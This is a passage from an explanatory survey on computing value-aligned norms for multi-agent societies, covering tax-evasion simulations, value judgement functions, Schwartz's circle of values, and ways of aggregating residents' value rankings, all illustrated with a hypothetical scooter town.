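| Tax rates, poorest group to richest | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% |
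| Shares of the fund returned, poorest to richest | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The norms that are best for equality are bad for fairness. They bring almost everyone to the same level of wealth, but evaders who escape detection keep the money that others pay in tax, and some end up much richer than the rest. The norms that are best for fairness do reasonably well on equality, although the search did not optimize for it. They tax the upper groups heavily, since uncaught evaders rise into those groups, and give much of the money to the middle, which also narrows the spread of wealth.

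These results depend on the chosen measures. At least thirty of the forty agents in the poorest group are honest, and under the "fair" norms that group gets back 2% of the fund. The fairness score leaves out these honest agents because it is based only on where the evaders end up. The same norms could have been rated as unfair under a different measure of fairness.

Multiplying the two scores also has an odd effect when one is negative, because lowering the other then raises the product. The equality norms get roughly 0.95 × −0.28 = −0.27. If their equality score were only 0.50 and they were just as unfair, the product would rise to −0.14. Montes and Sierra also try maximising whichever of the two scores is lower, which avoids this problem. The best norms then score 0.74 for each value. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extends the search to treat several values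 as separate objectives and to include groups of agents who hold different values.

### What a single norm contributes

A simulation scores a norm system as a whole. To divide the credit among the norms, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, which is a number from game theory rather than a moral value. A norm's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding that norm, taken over every possible order of adding the norms. The four norms' Shapley values add up to the system's improvement over having no norms.

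| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shares returned | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Chance of catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Total | 0.61 | 1.52 |

Each column comes from the system that is best for that value. A fine has no effect if the authority never catches anyone, so its contribution depends on the other norms in force. Models that add up a fixed score for each norm cannot represent this dependence, as Register and Report showed in the scooter town.

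### Judging the action instead

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, keep the fixed scores but derive them from moral judgements about actions. They define a value v by two value judgement functions, which rate each action a from −1 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy):

- α⁺(a) rates doing the action.
- α⁻(a) rates not doing it.

The ratings must satisfy α⁺(a) × α⁻(a) ≤ 0, so nobody can deserve praise both for doing something and for not doing it, or blame for both. The two ratings need not be exact opposites. For example, giving to charity may be praiseworthy while not giving is only neutral.

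A norm promotion function then turns these judgements into a score from −1 to 1 for each norm and value. Serramia and colleagues require it to meet five conditions:

- The score depends only on the two judgements and on whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits the action.
- Obliging and permitting the same action cannot have opposite effects on a value. Prohibiting it cannot have the same effect as either.
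- If the action is neutral both to do and to omit, every norm about it is neutral.
- If doing the action is praiseworthy, obliging or permitting it cannot demote the value and prohibiting it cannot promote the value.
- If doing the action is blameworthy, the reverse holds, and obliging it must be at least as bad as permitting it.

Many functions would satisfy these conditions. Serramia and colleagues propose a simple one:

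| Norm | Promotion of the value |
|---|---|
| Obligation | (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) ÷ 2 |
| Permission | k × (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) ÷ 2 |
| Prohibition | (α⁻(a) − α⁺(a)) ÷ 2 |

The authority chooses k, a number from 0 to 1, according to how much it wants permissions to count.

In one example, agents walking to a destination find litter and can clean it up or kick it aside. The society has two values, civility and timeliness. For civility, cleaning up litter that blocks the way scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0, since the agent did not drop it. For timeliness, cleaning scores −0.5 and leaving it scores 0.5. An obligation to clean therefore promotes civility by (0.8 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4 and timeliness by (−0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = −0.5.

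The society prefers civility, so civility has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. The norm's total is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.3. The table compares it with two alternatives, using k = 1. In each pair of judgements, the first rating is for doing the action and the second is for not doing it.

| Norm | Judgements for civility | Judgements for timeliness | Promotion of civility | Promotion of timeliness | Total |
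|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to clean litter in the way | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Obligation to clean all litter in sight | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Permission to kick litter aside | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The society can enact only one of the three norms, because the permission conflicts with both obligations and the second obligation covers the first. It should oblige agents to clean up the litter in their way.

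### Good deeds and compulsion

The formula handles optional good deeds badly. Serramia and colleagues draw on a view in ethics that an obligation promotes a value when the action is good to do and bad to omit, while a permission promotes it if the action is simply good to do. In terms of civility, cleaning up someone else's litter is good to do and neutral to omit, which suggests permitting it rather than requiring it. But k cannot exceed 1, so a permission for a praiseworthy action never scores higher than an obligation, and the method will never recommend leaving a good deed optional on grounds of civility. The five conditions don't require this, so a different formula could score the permission higher.

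The conditions do exclude another common objection to norms, that they force people. Suppose the scooter town adds freedom of choice to its values. Obliging riders to wear helmets and prohibiting helmets both take away a choice, but the second condition forbids the two norms from both demoting the same value. The functions also judge only the wearing of a helmet, while it is the compulsion that limits freedom of choice. If wearing a helmet and not wearing one are both neutral for freedom of choice, the third condition makes the obligation neutral too.

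### Judgements from a survey

Serramia and colleagues tried the method on data from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. They considered whether to permit or prohibit justified divorce and adoption by same-sex couples, with religion and permissiveness as the two values. They took the opinions of people who called religion important as the judgements for religion, and everyone else's as the judgements for permissiveness. They weighted each value by its group's share of the population.

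| Country | Share calling religion important | Their view of adoption and divorce | Everyone else's view | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.76 | permit both |
| Albania | 72% | −0.64, −0.33 | −0.58, −0.18 | prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 22% | −0.09, 0.01 | 0.12, 0.32 | permit both |

Serramia and colleagues assumed that not doing an action gets the opposite rating from doing it. When k is 1, a permission's score therefore equals the rating for doing the action. For adoption in Sweden, the total is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56.

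Serramia and colleagues conclude that an ordering of values is not enough. Sweden and the Czech Republic both rank permissiveness first, but religious Swedes approve of adoption by same-sex couples and religious Czechs slightly disapprove. The calculation does not really depend on values, though. It multiplies each group's average opinion by the group's share of the population and adds the results, which gives the average opinion of the whole country. Apart from rounding and missing answers, grouping people by an unrelated trait such as height would give the same total.

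The figures for Albania suggest another problem, since divorce scores −0.18 under "permissiveness", as if that value counted against it. The survey recorded what less religious Albanians think of divorce overall, which may reflect many values besides permissiveness. To fill in a value judgement function, a researcher would have to ask how good or bad divorce is from the standpoint of one value at a time.

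### One helmet rule, two answers

The scooter town's helmet rule shows how the two methods differ. Under the judgement method, if residents rate wearing a helmet at 0.8 for safety and riding without one at −0.4, the obligation to wear one promotes safety by (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6.

To use the outcome method, the council needs a model of the town. Suppose riders would suffer 100 head injuries a year if nobody wore a helmet, a helmet halves its wearer's head injuries, and one tenth of riders already wear one. The council also has to decide how to score safety, for example as 1 − injuries ÷ 50.

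| Situation | Injuries | Safety score | Gain over no rule | Judgement method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, 10% wear helmets | 95 | −0.9 | – | – |
| Rule, 20% wear helmets | 90 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Rule, everyone wears a helmet | 50 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A rule that most riders break scores low under the outcome method, but under the judgement method it scores the same as if everyone obeyed it. The judgement method is therefore more useful to a council when it is considering a new rule than when it is deciding whether to keep an old one.

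An outcome can also improve for reasons the council did not intend. Suppose nobody buys a helmet because of the rule, but a fifth of riders give up scooters for fear of a fine. Injuries fall from 95 to 76 and the safety score rises by 0.38, more than it did when the share of helmet wearers doubled. Judged by its effects, the rule promotes safety, even though it has not achieved its aim. The scores would reflect what those riders lost only if the council also scored freedom of movement.

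Defining promotion by a norm's aim is closer to the judgement method, though judging an action is not quite the same as judging an aim. Residents will praise registering by name for safety only if they expect it to make riders more careful, since registering is not safe in itself. Their judgement then contains a forecast, which they would have to state under the outcome method. Montes and Sierra call the earlier models of Serramia and colleagues implicitly deontological, meaning based on duties instead of results, but Serramia and colleagues describe their own method as "inherently utilitarian".

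Simulated effects still depend on assumptions about behaviour. In the tax example, the ten evaders keep evading however high the fine is, and the other 190 agents always pay. The model therefore cannot show fines deterring evasion, which is their usual purpose. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change if agents could decide whether to comply.

The outcome method needs a model of the society and a measure for each value, while the judgement method needs two ratings of every action for each value. For the 1,411 articles on the French consultation website and ten values, that could mean 28,220 ratings, twice as many as the support rates of 2018. The number falls when several norms regulate the same action, because the same two ratings cover obliging, permitting and prohibiting it.

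### Estimates from text and simulated societies

Language models may reduce this work. De la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski (2026), in *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text*, propose describing an action's aims and implications in words and using language models to extract the values involved. *Value Lens* (2025) divides the task into detecting which values are relevant to a decision and estimating how well each option fits them.

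*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a program that rates a sentence 1, 0 or −1 for a given value. These ratings resemble promotion, neutrality and demotion, but without degrees. The program had an F1 score of 0.66 on a standard test set, where 1 would mean no mistakes. A council that relied on it would have to check many of the ratings by hand.

People also disagree about such texts. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators read 1,000 short Russian texts and chose the main value in each from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. Two annotators read each text, with definitions to hand, and chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. They may disagree less than this suggests, because they had to pick a single value even if a text expressed several. For 95% of the texts, at least one of the two agreed with the label that two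 language models had chosen together.

Closely related values are particularly hard to separate. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) describes a system that looks up definitions of values to help classify political texts. For a sentence about a national defence force, it retrieved the correct definition, societal security, but also the definition of personal security. A council that lists rider safety and pedestrian safety as separate values could expect similar confusion.

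Reading a norm's text can reveal at most its aim and expected effects. Other researchers now study how agents respond to rules by simulating societies of language-model agents. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, each run by an AI agent that follows a written constitution. The experiment compared three starting constitutions, running each ten times for 100 rounds. Farms that began as norm enforcers produced much less in total than those that began as altruists or altruistic enforcers. Enforcement alone therefore did not make a society productive, although Bench-Capon had cited simulations in which norms collapse without it.

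*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) searches for constitutions that keep a simulated society stable, much as Montes and Sierra searched for tax rates. Each candidate constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language, and when several rules apply, agents follow the one with the highest priority. The designer no longer has to specify in advance who will break a rule, since the agents interpret it themselves. But the agents are language models, so a town would still have to find out whether its scooter riders respond to a rule in the same way.

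## Values that support or oppose one another, 2022–2026

Most of the models so far score each value separately, however a council works out what its norms promote. In 2017, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues explicitly assumed that values have no relationships with each other. Psychologists who survey people's values have found that values are related, and some computer scientists have begun to build these relationships into their models.

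### The circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges his ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values express similar motives, so one action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides express conflicting motives. The circle has four main groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | self-enhancement |
| Conservation | tradition, conformity, security | openness to change |
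| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | stimulation, self-direction | conservation |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between self-enhancement and openness to change. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), Schwartz based the original theory on a 56-item questionnaire answered by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch gave 53,472 people a questionnaire on these values. It measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups.

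The theory predicts that people who rate one value as important will tend to rate its neighbours on the circle as important too. The correlation between two values should weaken the further apart they are, so opposite values should have the lowest correlation, though it need not be negative.

*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports support for the theory from 82 countries. Much of the evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, which maps the values as points, with strongly correlated ones close together. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, point out that researchers then judge by eye whether the map looks circular, and that the technique is biased towards producing circles. They ran a stricter test on 318 sets of correlations covering 251,239 people. They sorted these into eight clusters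 with similar patterns, and only three fitted the circle well and matched Schwartz's order. The clusters differed in culture and in survey method, so either could explain the failures.

More recent studies have found some evidence of the circle outside questionnaires. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values that people showed in conversations. The average correlation fell from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposite ones, a weak form of the pattern the circle predicts. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) steered language models towards one value at a time, and the other values that shifted most formed continuous stretches of the circle.

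Values that are close together on the circle can still conflict in a particular case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) needed dilemmas between distant values for an experiment on AI advisers, and excluded most of the candidates because they set neighbouring values against each other. *CoopValue* (Tang and Yeh, 2026) has 1,778 scenarios, which together include a conflict between every pair of the ten values.

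The circle describes which values the same people tend to care about. That alone is no reason to stop adding values up. Every resident could care about both tradition and conformity, and a norm that promoted both could still be worth exactly the sum of the two. Whether addition works depends on the kind of connection:

| Connection between two values | Example | Does addition still work? |
|---|---|---|
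| The same people care about both | tradition and conformity | yes |
| A norm promotes one and demotes the other | Register, with safety and privacy | yes, if demotion counts as negative |
| Both include the same benefit | safety and health, which both cover head injuries | only after redefining them |
| They are worth more together than separately | freedom of movement and privacy, in the example below | no |

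### When two values are worth more together

Suppose the town gives safety 4, freedom of movement 2 and privacy 1, as in the 2017 formula. The residents also want to visit a clinic or a political meeting without anyone tracing the journey. This requires both freedom of movement and privacy, so the council adds 4 once to the score of any norm system that promotes both.

Three compatible norms each promote only one value. "Helmet" promotes safety, "No records" promotes privacy, and "Lend", which lets riders pass a scooter to a friend, promotes freedom of movement. The town can afford at most two of the three norms.

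| Norm system | Calculation | Value support |
|---|---|---|
| {Helmet} | 4 | 4 |
| {No records} | 1 | 1 |
| {Lend, Helmet} | 2 + 4 | 6 |
| {Lend, No records} | 2 + 1 + 4 | 7 |

Helmet is better than No records when each norm is taken alone, but worse when each is combined with Lend. The ranking therefore violates responsiveness, which requires that replacing a norm in a set with a better one always improves the set.

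As with Register and Report, no fixed scores for the norms can reproduce this ranking. Helmet would have to score more than No records in the first two rows and less in the last two. The 2020 method fails for the same reason, although it starts from an ordering. Once it ranks Helmet above No records, it must rank {Lend, Helmet} above {Lend, No records}.

The connection also changes how single norms compare. Anonymous used to lose to Helmet by 3 to 4, but because it promotes both freedom of movement and privacy, it now scores 7 by itself and wins. If the town has already adopted Anonymous, it already has the extra 4, so No records would add only 1 and Helmet is again the better addition. The council therefore can't rank Helmet and No records until it knows what else it will enact.

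{Lend, No records} beats {Lend, Helmet} only if the extra amount is more than 3, the difference between safety and privacy. If it is less, treating the values as unconnected still gives the right choice between these two sets, though it could give the wrong one elsewhere.

### Agents with opposed values

Some researchers use the circle to decide what simulated people care about. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, modelled the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 1,000 units of money and both get nothing if the other refuses.

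Each agent weighs wealth against fairness. Surveys suggest that people who care more about one tend to care less about the other, and Mercuur and colleagues simplified this to perfect opposition. If d is the difference between an agent's two weights, then

weight of wealth = 1 + d/2

weight of fairness = 1 − d/2

They compared these agents with data on how people play their first round. They also tested agents that learn which choices earn the most money, and agents that do what they think the other player expects.

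| Players | Average demand | Share of proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Agents with values | 561 | 82% |
| Agents that learn to earn money | 551 | 60% |
| Agents that follow expectations | 494 | 50% |

The agents with values came closest, but Mercuur and colleagues had chosen the average and spread of d to fit these figures. In the best fit, the average agent gave fairness a weight of 1.275 and wealth a weight of 0.725. People changed their behaviour slightly over ten rounds, which the agents with values could not do because their weights were fixed. No version of the experiment let the two weights vary independently, so we cannot tell whether assuming that the values oppose each other improved the results.

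Wealth and fairness do not always conflict in the game, even when their weights are perfectly opposed. Fairness is highest at an equal split, where the proposer demands 500. A proposer who raises a demand from 300 to 500 becomes richer and makes the split fairer, and more wealth means less fairness only above 500. A council could likewise be wrong to assume that a norm which promotes one value must demote the opposite value on the circle.

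### Value taxonomies

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) represents a different relationship, in which one value is a more specific form of another. Its taxonomy is a graph with general values at the top, narrower ones below, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. A value can have several parents. For example, equal treatment falls under both social justice and equality. Each item has an importance, and a parent's importance is the average of its children's.

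One example is fairness in uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody should ask for more help than they offer. That did not suit volunteers who support older people, since older people mostly ask for help and rarely offer it. These volunteers took fairness to mean sharing the work equally among themselves.

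To score a community's behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply how well it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then take the average. Suppose a community satisfies the balance of asking and offering at 0.5 and the equal sharing of work at 0.9, and that these have importances of 1 and 0.5. Its alignment with fairness is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475

These figures only illustrate the calculation. The published formula for the first property also inverts the ratio. It divides requests by offers, and higher ratios score higher, so the members who request the most and offer the least count as the fairest. Dividing offers by requests would correct this.

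A taxonomy can prevent double counting. The scooter town could place "fewer head injuries" under both safety and health, and the benefit of Helmet would still count once because the calculation uses the properties at the bottom of the taxonomy. But satisfying a property always adds the same amount, regardless of which others are satisfied. The taxonomy therefore cannot represent that freedom of movement and privacy are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

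### Putting the circle into the calculation

Karanik, Billhardt, Fernández and Ossowski represent interactions between values in *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024) by assigning an importance to every group of values as well as to each single value. A group's importance can differ from the sum of its members' importances. They based a version of this model on Schwartz's ten values and illustrated it by calculating how well different decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma align with an agent's values.

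Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (2025), extended this approach to the 19 narrower values and to actions that demote values. They start with the importance I of each value and adjust for every pair in the group. For two values, before rescaling,

I(v, w) = I(v) + I(w) + c × I(v) × I(w)

The coefficient c is −0.25 if both values belong to the same main group, 0 if their groups are next to each other, and 0.25 if their groups are opposite. Suppose an agent gives power an importance of 0.8, achievement 0.6 and universalism 0.5. Power and achievement belong to the same group, while power and universalism are opposites:

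- Power and achievement: 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.28
- Power and universalism: 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.40

Achievement matters more than universalism by itself but adds less to power, which is the same reversal as with Helmet and No records.

Both models handle degrees of promotion with a formula called the Choquet integral, which applies an adjustment only to the extent that an action promotes both values. If an action fully promotes power and half promotes universalism, the agent counts half of the pair's importance and half of power's own, or 0.5 × 1.40 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.10. Simple addition would give 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez calculate this separately for promoted and demoted values, then subtract the demoted result from the promoted one.

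They justify the coefficients by what people tend to prefer. Someone who cares about power probably cares about achievement too, so the pair counts for less than the sum of the two values. Few people care about both power and universalism, so that pair counts for more than its sum. The reduction makes sense where neighbouring values overlap in meaning, because adding them would count the overlap twice. The bonus is harder to defend, because promoting both values isn't worth more to the people who care about both just because there are few of them.

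Schwartz's circle could even give the wrong sign to the interaction between privacy and freedom of movement in the scooter town. Privacy isn't one of his ten values, but a council might reasonably place it near self-direction, along with freedom of movement. The model would then reduce the worth of the pair, although the residents value the two more together, a preference the council can learn only from them.

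Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez tested their model on a simulated British election. They gave a language model a summary of each main party's ideology and had it estimate which values the party promoted or demoted. They then modelled a left-wing and a right-wing voter based on earlier research on values and voting.

| Voter | Alignment with Labour | Alignment with the Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
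| Left-wing | 0.073 | 0.027 |
| Right-wing | 0.064 | 0.092 |

They next created 200 voters by slightly varying the two profiles, and 98% voted as their original profile did. Small changes in the importance of values therefore rarely changed the vote, but without a comparison with simple addition, the test can't show that the interactions between values matter. In a simulation of 250 voters with random preferences, those without a clear ideology leaned towards Labour, because the language model had found values that the Conservatives demoted but none that Labour demoted. An error in estimating how far a party promotes or demotes a value could therefore affect the vote more than any refinement in how values are combined.

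*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses a better control, though for a different task, detecting values in text. It compares a program that uses Schwartz's circle with one that uses the same values arranged in a circle in random order. If both did equally well, the real order would have contributed nothing. The same control would suit the simulated election. The paper's program penalises combinations of opposite values but doesn't forbid them, since a text may express a compromise.

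### The case for treating values as unconnected

The simple assumption requires far fewer judgements. The table shows how many numbers a council must state to give the worth of each value, of each value and each pair, or of every possible group of values.

| Values | Single values only | Single values and pairs | Every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 19 | 19 | 190 | 524,287 |

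The extra judgements are also harder to make, because an ordering of single values doesn't show how much two of them gain from each other. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez avoid the problem by assigning every pair one of three coefficients, but these come from a general theory rather than from the people concerned. Billhardt and Ossowski, who helped to develop the model with interactions, use a plain weighted sum in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* to keep the model simple and interpretable.

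Speed is a weaker argument when there are few values. A solver can handle pairs with one extra variable for each value and one for each connected pair. Ten values need 55 extra variables if every pair is connected, which is few compared with thousands of norms. With pairs included, however, the council can no longer rank norms individually and then build the best set from that ranking.

A council can sometimes keep the simple assumption by redefining its values. If safety and health both include head injuries, it can limit health to illness and fitness. Helmet then promotes only safety, and adding the values no longer counts the same benefit twice. Schwartz's theory treats values as a circular continuum, so the boundary between neighbouring values is partly a matter of choice. The council can draw it anywhere that leaves each benefit on one side.

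Redefining the values works if the council can credit every benefit to a particular norm, whatever other norms it enacts. This fails for {Lend, No records}. The council could add "untraceable travel" as a fourth value worth 4, but neither norm promotes that value on its own, so it would be on neither norm's list. Every other redefinition fails too, because it would still give each norm a fixed score.

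The council could instead add a package to the list of norms that contains both Lend and No records, give it a score of 7, and make it incompatible with each of the two separately. The 2017 formula would then rank the package correctly against {Lend, Helmet}. This is practical if only a few combinations matter and the council knows which ones.

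## Finding out how a society orders its values, 2018–2026

A council has to know how the town ranks values, whether it scores them singly or in packages. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and their colleagues assumed in their models that the authority already has a single ranking. But residents rank values differently, and there may be no obvious way to combine their rankings into one.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

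Suppose the scooter town consists of three groups of equal size:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | freedom of movement | safety | privacy |
| B | safety | privacy | freedom of movement |
| C | privacy | freedom of movement | safety |

Groups A and C prefer freedom of movement to safety, so freedom of movement wins that vote with two thirds of the residents. Groups A and B prefer safety to privacy, and groups B and C prefer privacy to freedom of movement. Each resident has a total order of the values, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The 2017 formula cannot assign numbers to the values, because no numbers fit a circular order.

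The council could vote between two of the values, then between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between safety and privacy, safety wins and then loses to freedom of movement. If it is between freedom of movement and privacy, privacy wins and then loses to safety. The value left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. Declaring a three-way tie avoids this, but it disregards a two-thirds majority on every pair.

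Cycles need a particular pattern of disagreement. If three people each pick one of the six total orders at random, 12 of the 216 possible results are cycles, or one in eighteen. No cycle can arise if nobody ranks safety last. Suppose a majority prefers freedom of movement to safety. Since none of these people puts safety last, they all rank privacy below it, so the same majority prefers freedom of movement to privacy. But the cycle above requires a majority that prefers privacy to freedom of movement. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction. Before worrying about cycles, a council could check whether its residents all agree that some particular value should not come last.

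### Fitting one value system to many

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value system that lies closest to everybody's. Each member i of the society states a number Pᵢ(v, v′) from 0 to 1 for every pair of values, where 1 means a full preference for v, 0 a full preference for v′, and 0.5 indifference. The consensus P is whatever minimises

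U_p = [the sum of wᵢ × |Pᵢ(v, v′) − P(v, v′)|^p over all members and all pairs]^(1/p)

The weight wᵢ is the member's influence. The authority chooses p, a number from 1 upwards that controls how heavily large disagreements count. The same formula combines people's judgements of how far an action promotes each value.

Suppose three residents with equal influence compare safety with privacy. One strongly prefers safety, at 0.9, and the other two lean towards privacy, at 0.4. Register again scores 1 for safety and 0 for privacy, and Anonymous scores the reverse.

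| p | What the consensus is | Safety against privacy | Preferred norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the median | 0.40 | Anonymous |
| 2 | the average | 0.57 | Register |
| ∞ | the midpoint between the two extremes | 0.65 | Register |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result for p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and the result for p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the disagreement of whoever is furthest from the consensus.

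Whether a method is utilitarian depends on what it adds up. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's weights to the same length and averages them. If a person's welfare is the weighted sum of what a policy achieves, choosing by the average weights maximises average welfare. The three residents' welfare adds up to 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7 under Register and 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.3 under Anonymous. A utilitarian of this kind picks Register, although two of the three residents prefer Anonymous. Unlike a vote, this calculation makes sense only if one resident's 0.9 can be compared with another's 0.4.

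Another rule, the Nash product, multiplies the residents' welfare instead of adding it, which favours options that leave nobody with very little. Here it also picks Register, by 0.144 to 0.036. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise between groups and compared their answers with the sum and the product. When both rules picked the same option, people mostly chose it too. The language model GPT-4 did so less often, so a council should be careful about asking a model what its residents would consider a fair compromise.

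None of this removes the cycle. If each of the three groups enters 1 for the value it prefers and 0 for the other, the consensus for freedom of movement over safety is 1 when p = 1, 0.67 when p = 2 and 0.59 when p = 3. The figures for safety over privacy and privacy over freedom of movement are the same, so the formula returns the cycle for every finite p. At p = ∞ it gives 0.5 for each pair, a three-way tie. The formula does not require the consensus to be transitive. Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the formula on only two values, and a cycle needs at least three.

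### A European consensus

The test used the 2017 European Values Study, which Serramia and colleagues later drew on to decide whether to permit divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The test treated each of 34 countries as one member. A country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness was the share of its people who call religion important, which ranged from 0.22 in the Czech Republic to 0.94 in Georgia.

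The last two columns below show the results of applying the later formula for permissions to the consensus figures. Permissions count in full, so a negative total means that the society should prohibit the action.

| Influence of each country | p | Religiosity over permissiveness | Total for permitting adoption | Total for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.17 | 0.16 |
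| by population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| by population | halfway | 0.512 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

("Halfway" is the p whose result is equally far from the results for 1 and ∞. It differs between preferences and judgements, so the authority can set p separately for each.)

With the same data, Europe would permit adoption by same-sex couples if large countries counted for more and p were 1, and would prohibit it in the other three cases. The survey gives the authority no basis for choosing p, and people who disagree about religion could well disagree about p too. Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest that future versions might let each member choose its own p.

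They also report that with equal influence the consensus prefers religiosity for every value of p. At p = 1 this preference is an artefact of the solver. Seventeen countries lean towards religiosity and seventeen towards permissiveness, so every figure from 0.48 (Lithuania) to 0.51 (Russia) fits equally well, and the software happened to return 0.504.

At p = ∞, the countries' weights drop out of the formula, and the consensus depends only on the two most extreme values. The consensus of 0.580 is the midpoint between the Czech Republic and Georgia, and the other 32 countries' values could change without affecting it, provided they stayed between those two. Lera-Leri and colleagues connect this result with John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. But it protects the member with the most unusual opinion, who need not be poor or vulnerable. It also rewards exaggeration. If Georgia reported 1.00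 instead of 0.94, the consensus would rise to 0.61.

### Reading values from an energy consultation

Few people can say how strongly they prefer one value to another. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, argue that people find it easier to choose between concrete options, and that these choices are more informative. They use a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and explained the choices in writing. The designers identified five values from these explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

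To estimate each person's ranking, Lera-Leri and colleagues rely on a method by Luciano Siebert and colleagues. It begins with a table that marks which values are relevant to which options. A value's importance is the total number of points that the person gave to the options it is relevant to. In one example, a participant gives the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points:

| Value | Relevant options with points | Importance |
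|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2 | 70 |

If the participant's explanations mention cooperation but not leadership, cooperation moves ahead and the tie disappears.

The explanations can also change the table of relevant values. Suppose nature and cooperation are both relevant to options 4 and 6, and someone justifies option 4 by citing nature and option 6 by citing cooperation. The first explanation suggests that nature matters more to this person, and the second suggests the reverse. The method resolves the conflict by marking cooperation as irrelevant to option 4 and nature as irrelevant to option 6. This makes the record consistent, but nobody checks with the participant, who may have cared about both values each time or had no settled ranking.

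The starting table marks cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six options, so every point a person gives counts toward it, and no other value can rank above it unless the explanations change the table. The two most popular options, in which the municipality takes the lead or the residents generate their own energy, are marked as relevant to all five values. They received about 51 points per person on average, and those points give no information about how people rank the values. Much of the estimated ranking therefore comes from the designers' view of which values are relevant to each option.

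For these rankings, Lera-Leri and colleagues minimise the distance between each value's position in the consensus and its position in each person's list. In the scooter town's cycle, every value is first for one group, second for another and third for the last, so the consensus ties all three in position 2. The 2020 ranking method can at least work with a tie, which it couldn't do with a cycle.

### Letting groups keep different value systems

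A consensus may represent nobody. For example, the three residents' average of 0.57 is a mild preference for safety that none of them has. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let a society settle on several value systems instead of one.

Each person starts with their own weights for the values and ratings of the options, and states how far they are willing to move on each. The procedure links two people if their value systems differ by less than either will tolerate. At every step each person moves towards the people they are linked to, while their original views pull them back. Links form and break as the distances change. The people who remain connected at the end share one value system, the one that maximises their total satisfaction. A person's satisfaction with a set of weights is

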